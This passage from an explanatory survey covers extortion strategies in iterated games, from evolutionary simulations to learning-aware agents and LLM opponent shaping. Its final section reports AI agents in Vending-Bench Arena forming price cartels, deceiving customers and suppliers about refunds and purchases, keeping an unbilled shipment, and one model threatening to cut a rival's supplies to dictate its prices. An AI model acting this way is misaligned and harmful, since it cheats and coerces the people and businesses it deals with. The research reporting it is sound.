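To test how much extortion mattered, the same researchers reran their simulations and barred every strategy close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and the largest populations rarely reached cooperation. But players in those simulations could change strategy only in small steps. When they could jump to any strategy in the set, they could leave defection more directly, so extortion is probably less essential where agents can make large changes.

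### Why very small populations are different

A player never plays against itself. This makes no difference in a population of thousands, but in a population of three, each player meets its own kind less often than that kind's share of the population would suggest. Extortioners benefit most from this because they do badly against each other.

In a population of just one extortioner and one player using the generous strategy, the extortioner earns 2.5 points and the generous player 1.5. With three players, the extortioner is ahead by a quarter of a point, and with four, the two strategies tie, whatever the mix. The generous strategy is ahead in populations of five or more, and in a population of 100 it leads by almost half a point.

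The general threshold is a population size of one more than the extortion factor $\chi$. Suppose one player in a population of $M$ stops extorting and gives in to the others. It gains some surplus $g$ from each match, while each extortioner gains $\chi g$ from its single match with this player, an average of $\chi g/(M-1)$ over its $M-1$ matches. Giving in therefore pays better than extorting only if $M - 1 > \chi$. An extortioner with a factor of 3 can hold out in a population of three, and one with a factor of 100 in a population of a hundred.

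Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund illustrate this with an extortioner whose factor is 100, in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. It earns 1.13 from win-stay, lose-shift, which earns 0.01 in return but gets 2 from its own kind. The table shows the averages when 40% of the players use win-stay, lose-shift and the rest extort:

| Population | Win-stay, lose-shift earns | Extortioner earns |
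|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Five players | 0.51 | 0.57 |

In the group of five, each win-stay, lose-shift player has only one partner of its own kind and three extortioners. When the researchers reran their simulations and let players also play against themselves, win-stay, lose-shift did well even in small populations and extortion lost most of its advantage. This is good evidence that extortion has an advantage in small populations because players don't play against themselves.

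### Two populations that adapt at different speeds

Extortioners also avoid playing each other if they belong to one population and all their opponents belong to another, as with buyers and sellers. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund were thinking of host animals and the microbes that live inside them. However, separation alone isn't enough to sustain extortion, because extortioners that have taught the other side to cooperate can gain by switching to constant defection, which earns them 5 points a round until the other side stops cooperating.

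Extortioners' success depends on whether the other side has time to respond before selection acts. Suppose microbes adapt fully to their own host within its lifetime. A host that always defects then faces defecting microbes for most of its life and earns about 1 point a round, while a host that extorts has cooperative microbes and earns 3.73, so it leaves more offspring. If the microbes adapted no faster than the hosts, a defecting host could earn 5 points a round and reproduce before they reacted.

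In the preprint *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts with 20 microbes each, all of which cooperated at first. When both sides evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the microbes evolved 200 times faster, they did better for a while by cheating their hosts, but then the hosts began to extort them. Hilbe and colleagues remark that the host benefits from being "pigheaded". In the end the hosts earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation, and more than ten times as much as the microbes, whose payoff was close to zero.

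Biologists call this advantage of slow adaptation the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, where a species has to keep evolving just to hold its place. The paper shows one typical run at each of the two speeds, so it establishes that slow adaptation can favour extortion but not how much slower one side has to be.

### Larger groups and networks

All these games have two players at a time. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute, and the group multiplies the contributions and shares the result equally. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) studied a population playing such games in groups of different sizes. In small groups, extortioners again helped cooperation to start and generous strategies kept it going. Generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer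 than six, but in groups of eight the population ended up with either defectors or extortioners.

Group size therefore has the opposite effect to population size. A generous player can tie its payoff only to the average payoff of everyone else in its group. In a large group, one defector's gain hardly moves that average, because the defector's partners lose at the same time. The generous strategy in the simulations could withstand a defector only in groups of up to six. Strategies that react more strongly can survive in larger groups, but they must be less generous as the group grows. The extortioners that do well in large groups aren't exploiting cooperators, since a population of them earns no more than a population that always defects.

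On a network, players meet the same few neighbours repeatedly, and extortioners might profit from having cooperative ones. But when players copied neighbours who earned more, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) found little difference between a network and a population where anyone could meet anyone. Their second paper that year, *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), compared copying with myopic updating, in which players choose a strategy by its immediate payoff instead of copying a neighbour. Extortion and unconditional cooperation never survived under copying, but under myopic updating both survived alongside always-defect, win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat if the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others.

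Shen, Gao and colleagues (2022) report a more favourable result for extortion in *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*. They placed 2,000 players in overlapping groups of three, where a few players belonged to many groups, and the players copied neighbours with higher scores. Extortion persisted, and Shen and colleagues call it evolutionarily stable. But defectors were the most common, and with an extortion factor of 2 the extortioners' share stayed low. The players could also choose only cooperation, defection or extortion. The two strategies that most reliably displace extortioners (tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift) weren't available, which may be why extortion survived here and not in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations with copying.

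### Extorting only some opponents

In Knight and colleagues' tournament of 204 strategies, three extortioners each won at least 85% of their matches but ranked near the bottom. One came 202nd, and the other two, with extortion factors of 2 and 4, finished just ahead of it. The strategy that always defects won 93% of its matches and came 203rd. The highest-scoring strategy won only 23% of its matches but averaged 2.94 points a round.

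The leading strategies, which algorithms had trained to maximise their score, had learned to cooperate with each other but behave like extortioners towards many of the weaker entrants. Knight and colleagues also used the match results to simulate a population that began with equal shares of every strategy except those that knew how long a match would last. Only 39 strategies ended up with more than 1% of the population, and the two with the highest scores had the largest shares. So extortion can succeed under evolution, provided that the extortioner recognises which opponents will tolerate it.

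Adami and Hintze had similarly suggested that zero-determinant players with a recognisable tag could cooperate with each other and coerce everyone else. The equaliser from the start of this section always loses to constant defectors, but a tagged version would drive them out once it made up more than 20% of the population.

Under the payoffs in the first table, tagged extortioners with a factor of 3 would earn 3 points from each other. They would then replace unconditional cooperators entirely, instead of levelling off at four ninths of the population. They could also displace constant defectors. Tit-for-tat players could keep them out only while extortioners made up less than half the population, and players using the generous strategy only while extortioners made up less than a quarter.

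Adami and Hintze expect such an advantage to be short-lived, because others can imitate the tag or learn to recognise it. If the equaliser's opponents also cooperate among themselves and defect against tagged players, the tagged players must make up more than 69% of the population to win, rather than 20%.

### Learners with different learning rates

In the models so far, players mostly copy or inherit successful strategies. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) instead studied populations made up entirely of naive learners. Each of the 2,500 learners could adjust its reciprocity (the chance that it cooperates after the other player cooperates) and its forgiveness (the chance that it cooperates after the other player defects). At each step, every learner played all the others in a donation game with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1/2, then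 moved both probabilities in the direction that most increased its average payoff.

When all the learners had the same learning rate, they all ended up defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average of 0.2, the population reached generous tit-for-tat. Its members almost always returned cooperation, forgave about half of all defections and earned nearly as much as unconditional cooperators would.

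To see why, let $r$ be the difference between an opponent's reciprocity and its forgiveness. If a learner cooperates slightly more often, the opponent will cooperate more often too, by $r$ times as much. The learner pays $c$ for each unit of extra cooperation and gets back $b\,r$, so cooperating more pays only when

$$r > \frac{c}{b} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

At the start, strategies are spread at random, few opponents meet this condition, and everyone moves towards defection. Fast learners get there first and lose both their reciprocity and their forgiveness, while slow learners have hardly changed. In a population that mostly defects, forgiving lowers a player's payoff a lot, but reciprocating cooperation barely affects it because hardly anybody cooperates. The slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness but keep most of their reciprocity. Once nobody forgives, enough players still reciprocate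 to make cooperation worthwhile, and the slow learners begin to cooperate more, followed by the fast learners. When everyone learns at the same rate, too little reciprocity survives for this to happen.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the rates halfway. Populations that had reached the unforgiving stage with varied rates went on to cooperate even when all the learners then got the same low rate. Those that had reached it with uniform rates went on to defect even when the rates then varied. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed learners that had reached generous tit-for-tat, in 500 trials with each kind of population. Populations with varied rates always recovered full reciprocity, and those with uniform rates never did.

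Cooperation can also arise without varied rates, since small random errors in learning had a similar effect in populations with uniform rates. But no amount of variation helps if the benefit of cooperation is too small compared with the cost, and in populations of ten the outcome often depended on chance.

The slow learners look much like extortioners. According to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, a player in the donation game is an extortioner if it never forgives a defection and returns cooperation with a probability between $c/b$ (here 1/2) and 1. A slow learner that returns cooperation 80% of the time and has almost stopped forgiving defections is close to an extortioner with a factor of 2. Wolfe and Plotkin don't describe their learners this way. If the comparison is right, extortion helps cooperation start among learners much as it does under selection, and then disappears as the population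 becomes more generous. Wolfe and Plotkin's model leaves out strategies that also react to a player's own last move, and they note that extortionate strategies of this kind might change the result.

### A market with a few widely copied AI models

None of these studies modelled a market where AI agents buy and sell, so any comparison with one is inference. In such a market, three AI models could do most of the trading, each running as thousands of copies.

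Extortion does well in a small population because an extortioner rarely plays its own kind. Copies of a popular model, however, would often trade with each other, so it would be a mistake to treat three such models as a population of three and conclude that extortion will persist. If a model extorted everyone it met, its copies would keep one another down to the payoff for mutual defection, and customers would have reason to replace it with a more cooperative model. The small-population results fit better if three companies each run a single agent that deals only with the other two.

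A market with fixed roles is more worrying. If one model sets prices for most sellers and many small buyers adjust to it, the sellers' agents seldom deal with each other. If the developer also updates the model only twice a year while the buyers adapt every day, the sellers resemble the slowly evolving hosts. But rare updates to a model's weights don't guarantee that its behaviour stays fixed. A model that learns in context can adapt within a single negotiation, and may then be the one that gives in, like the frozen network that Weis and colleagues' new network learned to extort.

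Copies of the same model might also recognise each other, from their writing style or from something their developer built in. They could then cooperate with each other and extort everyone else, which would remove the main limit on the spread of extortion. A widely used model would probably start with a large enough market share to pass the thresholds for tagged players. Rivals could try to imitate it, but that may be harder than faking a simple tag, especially if the developer can give its copies a secret way to identify one another.

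The results on learning rates suggest a different danger. Copies that receive the same update at the same time include no slow learners and lack the variety of starting strategies that slow learners preserved in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. If the copies learn selfishly, they may all end up constantly defecting, which would benefit no extortioner. Models that several developers update at different speeds would be more like the population that learned to cooperate, provided that at least some of them reciprocate at first.

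## How learning agents discover extortion

In the populations of the previous section, extortion came from random mutation or from researchers who added it. An agent that learns from its own rewards has to discover it. Ordinary learners usually don't, and when two of them play the prisoner's dilemma, both usually end up defecting. Agents do discover extortion when researchers reward them over a longer period in which the other agent also learns.

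### Why naive learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each agent a memory-one strategy and a probability of cooperating in the first round, five adjustable numbers in all. Call X's numbers $\theta_X$ and Y's $\theta_Y$, and let $V_X$ be the total reward that X can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A naive learner repeatedly makes the update

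$$\theta_X \leftarrow \theta_X + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_X} V_X(\theta_X, \theta_Y),$$

which moves its strategy in the direction that most increases its own reward, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\delta$. The update leaves out the fact that Y is about to make an update of its own, and that X's behaviour affects which way Y will move.

A naive learner can still learn to cooperate with a partner that already returns cooperation, as the toy learner did against tit-for-tat. But two learners with random starting strategies rarely return cooperation reliably enough to make it worthwhile, so each gains by cooperating less. As they defect more, each has fewer chances to discover that the other would have responded to cooperation.

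Most of the experiments in this section use the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Each player gets 1 point a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Foerster and colleagues set every payoff 2 points lower, which leaves the incentives unchanged, so this section adds 2 to their results. With that adjustment, their pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 points a round over 50 training runs, almost exactly what two players who always defect would get.

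### Counting the other player's learning

Now suppose X plays Y over many stages, and Y makes a naive update after each one. X is rewarded for the whole series. In the simplest version that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, use, X keeps one strategy throughout and looks for the one that achieves

$$\max_{\theta_X}\;\sum_{m=0}^{M} V_X\big(\theta_X, \theta_Y^{(m)}\big), \qquad \theta_Y^{(m+1)} = \theta_Y^{(m)} + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_Y} V_Y\big(\theta_X, \theta_Y^{(m)}\big).$$

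Here $\theta_Y^{(m)}$ is Y's strategy after $m$ updates and $\eta$ is Y's learning rate. X tries to find the strategy that earns it the most in total while Y learns to do well against X. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and they call an agent trained this way learning-aware.

The toy learner shows how the new objective changes which strategy is best. Suppose it starts by cooperating half the time and, after each stage, changes its probability of cooperating by a tenth of the slope of its payoff. The table adds up X's average points per round in each stage, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from earlier sections:

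| Stages that X counts | X always defects | X plays tit-for-tat | X extorts, χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 28.7 | 33.5 |

If X counts only one or two stages, it does best by defecting, because the learner still cooperates often enough to be worth exploiting. If it counts three or more, extortion earns more. Constant defection teaches the learner to stop cooperating by the sixth stage, while extortion teaches it to cooperate in every round by the eighth. Tit-for-tat teaches cooperation faster, but X then shares the gains equally.

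X can do even better if it can change its strategy during the game. Once the learner always cooperates, X could defect for one stage, extort for two while the learner recovers, and then repeat the cycle. This would earn X about 4.07 points a round instead of the 3.73 it gets from steady extortion, and would leave the learner with 1.24 instead of 1.91. The learner never catches up because each update responds to the stage that has just ended.

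### LOLA and M-FOS

Foerster and colleagues called their method LOLA, after the initials of the paper's title. A LOLA agent looks one step ahead. It estimates the naive update $\Delta\theta_Y$ that Y is about to make and chooses its own update to increase $V_X(\theta_X, \theta_Y + \Delta\theta_Y)$. To a good approximation, this adds one term to the naive rule:

$$\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_Y} V_X\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_X}\nabla_{\theta_Y} V_Y.$$

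The first factor measures how much a change in Y's strategy would help X. The second measures how much X can alter the direction of Y's next update by changing its own strategy.

Two LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points a round, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged 0.72 and the naive learner 0.46. The LOLA agent took about one and a half times as much of the surplus as the naive learner, which still did far better than it would have with another naive learner. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that anticipated a LOLA update instead of a naive one, but it gained nothing from doing so when it played a LOLA agent.

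The original LOLA method must know or estimate the opponent's parameters, and it assumes that the opponent is naive. That assumption is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022), which tries to correct this, calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, dropped the assumption. Their agent, M-FOS, treats each stage as one move in a larger game of 100 stages. Before each stage it sees the strategies that both players have just used, and it chooses its own next one. It learns by trial and error which choices lead to a high total, so it needs no theory of how its opponent learns. With 2 added to these payoffs as well, the scores per round were:

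| M-FOS plays against | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner would have earned at least 0 by always defecting. An extortioner with a fixed strategy can't push a fully trained opponent below 0, and in this game it can never average more than 1.5. M-FOS came close to that maximum over a whole series, including the stages before its opponent had learned to cooperate. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between defection and something like extortion.

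To test M-FOS without this lag to exploit, Lu and colleagues gave it an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and take a thousand learning steps against it before playing. M-FOS then settled on a close approximation to zero-determinant extortion, which Press and Dyson had described only ten years earlier, and averaged 1.29. Lu and colleagues knew of no learning algorithm that had discovered such a strategy before. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the researchers were surprised both by M-FOS's extortion and by LOLA's rediscovery of tit-for-tat.

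The score against LOLA is less reliable than the others. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two different optimisation methods and reported the better result. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA scored almost the same, at 0.97 and 0.98, so whether an agent learns to exploit LOLA depends on the optimisation method.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which introduced a simpler successor to M-FOS called Shaper, also reports extortion-like policies in the Coin Game, where the moves are more complicated. Two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains a point for each coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

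LOLA agents did much worse against each other in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. Against naive learners, LOLA learned to go straight while they learned to swerve, which earned it 0.94 a round. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because they both committed to going straight and usually crashed. M-FOS usually gave way to LOLA and lost 0.94 a round, because LOLA had committed itself after its first update. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting strategy as well, it could commit before LOLA did, and it averaged 0.5 while LOLA averaged −1.5.

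### From extortion to cooperation

Two LOLA agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma although each tries to shape the other for its own benefit. To explain why, Meulemans and colleagues began with memory-one strategies, for which they could calculate rewards and updates exactly.

Learning-aware agents trained against naive learners with random starting strategies learned to extort them, even when the agents started as constant defectors. A constant defector can improve how it shapes the learner only by occasionally cooperating after a round in which it defected and the learner cooperated. This sacrifices very little reward, because such rounds are rare in a population of defectors, but it teaches the learner that cooperating can increase its own reward. Once the learner starts cooperating, the agent can extort it.

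Meulemans and colleagues compared the strategies from 64 training runs with Press and Dyson's formula and found a close fit, whereas random strategies fitted badly. They didn't expect an exact match, because the formula describes payoffs in an endless game against an opponent that may already have finished learning, while these agents were also rewarded for what they earned during learning.

Next, they let two trained extortioners learn from playing each other. Both became cooperative. Each faced an opponent that cooperated more when its partner did, so each could raise its own payoff by cooperating a little more. As both did so, their strategies stopped being extortionate. The populations that Hilbe and colleagues simulated moved from extortion to generosity for much the same reason.

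These agents had extortionate strategies and used the shaping objective against naive learners, but against each other they made naive updates, which treated the opponent's strategy as fixed. If one of them had been able to plan around the other's slower adaptation, it would have had a reason to go on extorting. Meulemans and colleagues expect this to happen when one learning-aware agent observes another learning. They chose not to test their final algorithm against LOLA because their agents would see LOLA's entire training as one learning process, repeat it many times and learn to extort it.

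They then trained agents in mixed groups, where a learning-aware agent plays both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. It learns to extort rather than defect because extortion works on the naive learners, but it shifts from extortion towards cooperation when it plays other learning-aware agents. In these groups, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other, even when they all started out defecting almost constantly. Constant defection is no longer an equilibrium in such a group, because a defector could earn more by shaping the naive learners' behavior.

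Groups containing only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. These agents change their strategies only after a full series of games, so none of them sees another learn during a series. They therefore get no evidence that returning cooperation would change anyone's behaviour, and end up in the same position as naive learners.

### A learning rule that could find extortion

Exact calculation is possible only in very simple games, so Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a trial-and-error method for neural networks. They trained recurrent networks on series of 20 games, each lasting ten rounds. The learning-aware networks could remember the entire series, while the naive ones could remember only the current game and updated their weights between games.

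The results matched the calculations. When the learning-aware networks trained only against naive ones, they kept their opponents' defection low early in the series and exploited them towards the end. After training in a group where three quarters of the opponents were naive, the learning-aware networks cooperated with each other. They had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

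Other learning rules failed on the same task. The naive networks played 16 games in parallel and averaged over them before each update, so any single move had little effect on what they learned. A rule that doesn't correct for this gives too much weight to the reward from the current game. Agents trained with either the M-FOS rule for neural networks or a standard rule defected from the start against naive opponents and earned less than COALA-PG agents. In mixed groups, the agents trained with these rules all ended up defecting.

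Extortion was advantageous in all these experiments, but only some algorithms discovered it, which is some evidence that agents won't always discover extortion when it would benefit them. The obstacle was technical, though, and COALA-PG removed it without access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule.

### Why a longer look-ahead made LOLA worse

A LOLA agent simulates one step of its opponent's learning before choosing its own update, but agents can also simulate more steps. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents that simulated between 1 and 20 steps. They found that agents simulating few steps cooperated, while those simulating many earned little.

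The simulated opponent starts with the real opponent's current strategy. After one or two simulated steps, it still plays much like the real opponent, which is itself an extortioner, so the agent learns both how to shape a learner and what works against an extortioner. After twenty steps, the simulated opponent has given in. The agent therefore prepares to extort an opponent that gives in, but the real opponent is preparing to do the same and doesn't give in.

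The low scores could also have meant that the agents had learned to defect all the time. To check, Meulemans and colleagues froze a strategy learned with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen strategy drew the learner into unequal cooperation, which a constant defector couldn't have done. The two LOLA agents had been extorting each other, and as the earlier calculations showed, two extortioners can reduce each other's payoffs to the level of mutual defection.

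Adding the ordinary naive update to the long look-ahead improved the agents' scores because it made each agent respond to how the other was actually playing. A longer look-ahead hurt performance here because it relied on the false assumption that the other agent would yield.

### Who cleans the river

Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Agents get a point for each apple they pick. Patches of dirt collect in the river, and fewer apples grow as the dirt builds up, until none grow once there are three patches. One player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and the other can stay and pick the new apples. Either player can also "zap" the other at close range, which usually freezes the victim for five steps.

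A learning-aware agent trained against naive ones taught them to do more of the cleaning than it did itself. It also taught them to zap less, which left both players more time for useful work. The river was cleaner, there were more apples, and its naive partners earned more on average than naive agents paired with agents trained by the other methods. In mixed groups, the learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly among themselves and zapped each other less.

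The naive agents were therefore better off with a skilled shaper than with a poor one. That doesn't make the arrangement fair, since they did more of the work and the comparison doesn't include a partner that did half the cleaning. As with the threats discussed earlier, whether the shaper looks like a benefactor or an extortioner depends on the baseline. It may well be both, because an extortioner gains from increasing the total when it can take most of the increase.

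### Adapting and extorting in the same network

Meulemans and colleagues had to build two kinds of agent, naive ones that update often and learning-aware ones that update rarely. Each network that Weis and colleagues trained on the prisoner's dilemma played both roles. It acted as a naive learner within a game, when it adapted in context, and more like a learning-aware agent between games, when its weight updates could reinforce ways of exploiting an opponent's adaptation.

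In the main experiment, each network played half its games against another learning network and half against randomly drawn memory-one strategies. It received no direct information about which kind of opponent it faced. Weis and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and one of their own, in which the network learns to predict how games unfold and uses its predictions to look 15 rounds ahead. With both algorithms, the networks learned to cooperate with each other, and the result held across ten training runs.

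Weis and colleagues trace this outcome through a series of steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. Random opponents make it worthwhile to adapt during a game, because no fixed strategy does well against all of them.
2. A network that adapts can be extorted, like the frozen network in the first section.
3. Two extortioners make each other more cooperative during the game.
4. Cooperation then earns both of them more, so the weight updates reinforce it and later games begin from a more cooperative position.

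Partway through training in the main experiment, the networks opened their games by trying to extort each other, and cooperation rose as the game continued. When the opponent turned out to be a fixed strategy that didn't reward cooperation, they mostly defected.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, so that the networks trained only against each other. The networks then had no reason to learn to adapt during a game, and they ended up defecting. In the other, they kept the random strategies but told each network at the start whether it faced another learner and, if not, exactly which strategy it faced. The networks defected again. A network that already knows its opponent doesn't need to work out how to respond during the game, so the other network can do little to shape its behaviour.

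The second and third steps were less consistent than the overall result. Under the predictive algorithm, the extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round from the frozen network, more than its victim got but less than the 1 point each of two cooperators would get. Under the standard algorithm it earned about 1.25. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether that extortioner was more skilful or its victim was easier to exploit. Pairs of extortioners trained with the standard algorithm also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

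### A small language model

All the agents so far were small networks or sets of five probabilities. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried the same idea with Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google. Two copies played the prisoner's dilemma by producing the letter C or D. The naive copy updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five games and also received a running count of the outcomes.

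Without a shaper, both copies learned to defect and earned 1 point a round. When a shaper was present, it averaged 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it until the shaper was defecting almost all the time. Opponents less inclined to cooperate at the start needed longer encouragement, but also ended up with almost nothing. A naive learner given extra information about past moves, but not rewarded for shaping, did not produce the same effect.

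The opponent would have got 1 point a round by defecting, so by the end it was doing a poor job of learning to increase its own reward. It had probably almost stopped trying to defect, and so seldom received the higher reward for doing so. This is similar to Christiano's point, described in the second section, that implicit extortion takes fewer resources as the target experiments less.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also used shaping to help both players. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can each catch a hare alone or cooperate to catch a stag, which is worth more. Naive pairs usually settled for hares and averaged 1.30 points, but with a shaper both players averaged 3.96. The shaper had no reason to exploit its opponent, because the stag was the best outcome for both. When the researchers changed the shaper's own payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation,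 it cooperated and taught its opponent to cooperate too. The same method can produce a helpful partner or an exploitative one, depending on what the shaper is rewarded for.

### Two readings of the results

Weis and colleagues see their results as a route to cooperation. Language models already learn in context and train on a wide variety of tasks. If varied partners are enough, ordinary training might lead AI agents to cooperate without anyone programming them to do so or building special shaping algorithms. Meulemans and colleagues also emphasise that selfish agents can teach each other to cooperate. These are real achievements, because ordinary learners in the same games nearly always defect.

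But the route passes through extortion, and an agent can get stuck there if its opponent doesn't adapt in turn. A commercial model whose weights are rarely updated might give in during a negotiation, like the network that Weis and colleagues froze. A supplier with access to the same model could train its own agent against it to find out which tactics work. The model could protect itself by adapting less, but it would miss some chances to cooperate.

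Even if learning agents can't plan around how other agents adapt, the people using them can. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who may give false information to their own learning agents. In one of their examples, two firms use agents to decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total production rises. Each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each earns a profit of 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's profit rises to 1/32 and the rival's falls to 1/64.

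If both firms try to influence each other this way, each claims a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50, 28% less than if both had been honest. Buyers benefit from the lower price. Unlike extortioners in the prisoner's dilemma, the firms do not shift to cooperation.

The results probably differ between games because yielding has different effects in each. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player yields to an extortioner by cooperating, and if both players yield, both gain. In Chicken, a driver yields by swerving, which gives the other driver the advantage, and if neither yields, they crash. Producers who flood a market also harm each other, but less severely. Results from the prisoner's dilemma therefore don't show that mutual extortion generally leads to cooperation, and even in that game it didn't when LOLA agents looked too far ahead.

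Cooperation among stronger agents doesn't protect weaker ones. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents against a mixture of equals and naive learners. The agents learned to cooperate with their equals, but the mixture included naive learners because extorting them gave the stronger agents a reason to learn reciprocity. Similarly, well-equipped firms in a market could deal fairly with one another while the agents that ordinary customers use accept worse terms.

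The experiments are too small to show how likely that is. The only language model tested was small, and it could choose between two moves but could not argue, promise or threaten in words. Agents trained in groups, but every game had only two players. In a game with many players, a single agent usually has less influence on what any other agent learns, which could make shaping harder. The players also had equal or mirror-image opportunities in each game, apart from the altered payoffs in one of the language-model experiments. No player could outlast an opponent by being wealthier, or cut off something the opponent needed.

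The mixed groups also don't show what happens to an agent that stays naive for a long time. Meulemans and colleagues restarted the naive learners for each new series of games, so no victim carried its experience from one extortioner to the next. Outside the laboratory, a naive agent's owner might notice its losses and replace it, or might miss them for lack of better results to compare them with.

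## Threats and cartels among language-model agents in simulated markets

Unlike the learners in the previous section, large language models can make promises and threats in words, deal with several rivals at once, and refuse to sell something that another agent needs. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests how they use these abilities in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which each agent runs a vending machine and competes with the others for customers. In the first half of 2026, agents in this simulation formed price cartels, and one tried to dictate a rival's prices by threatening to cut off its supplies.

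### How the arena works

The arena is the competitive version of *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' single-player test. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for its location and goes out of business if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or cheat, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

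All the machines in the arena stand at the same location, so customers can buy from another seller if one charges too much. The agents can email, trade with and pay each other, but each gets its own score. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 games, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because every agent used a human name. They could also complain to management. Every complaint got the same automatic reply saying that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing further happened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

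At least one test gave the agents a harsher goal than making money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview quotes the instructions, which told each agent to outperform its competitors and out-earn them by as much as possible. The instructions also said that at the end of the year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", and that the rest would be shut down.

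Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, who cares only about its own points, an agent that has to finish ahead of its rivals gains nothing from an agreement that enriches everyone equally. It can also gain by spending money to harm a rival, as long as the rival loses more.

### A rival that depended on its supplier

Andon Labs first reported a trend towards this sort of conduct in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model averaged $8,018 over five single-player runs, above the previous record of $5,478 set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, it did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund, deceiving suppliers about its past purchases, and trying to coordinate prices with competitors. Futurism reports that it formed a price cartel in the arena.

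Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave Andon Labs an earlier version to test against Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. That version was substantially more aggressive than either. It turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed it for. According to Anthropic, neither of the other models did anything like this.

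The supply threat closely resembles the wholesaler's ultimatum in the second section. The baseline is continued deliveries, the demand concerns prices, the conditional harm is an empty machine, and the threat is believable because the supplier can stop selling. A wholesaler that profits from its deliveries loses money by stopping them, but an agent that has to outperform its customer might well want to stop them anyway. This makes the threat more credible, because the agent loses little or nothing by carrying it out, but also harder to distinguish from ordinary competition, since rivals don't normally owe each other supplies.

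On either view, the customer could no longer set its own prices freely and stay in business. The agent had gained control over others, the third sense of domination, by trading.

The system card doesn't state how many games Andon Labs ran or how often the model made such threats. Anthropic couldn't provide the final version for testing, but expects it to behave at least modestly better because it scored higher on prosocial behaviour in other tests. Few of those tests involved both multiple agents and long runs. The episode shows that a model can work out this tactic when told only to win, but not how common the tactic is.

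### Price wars and "market stabilization"

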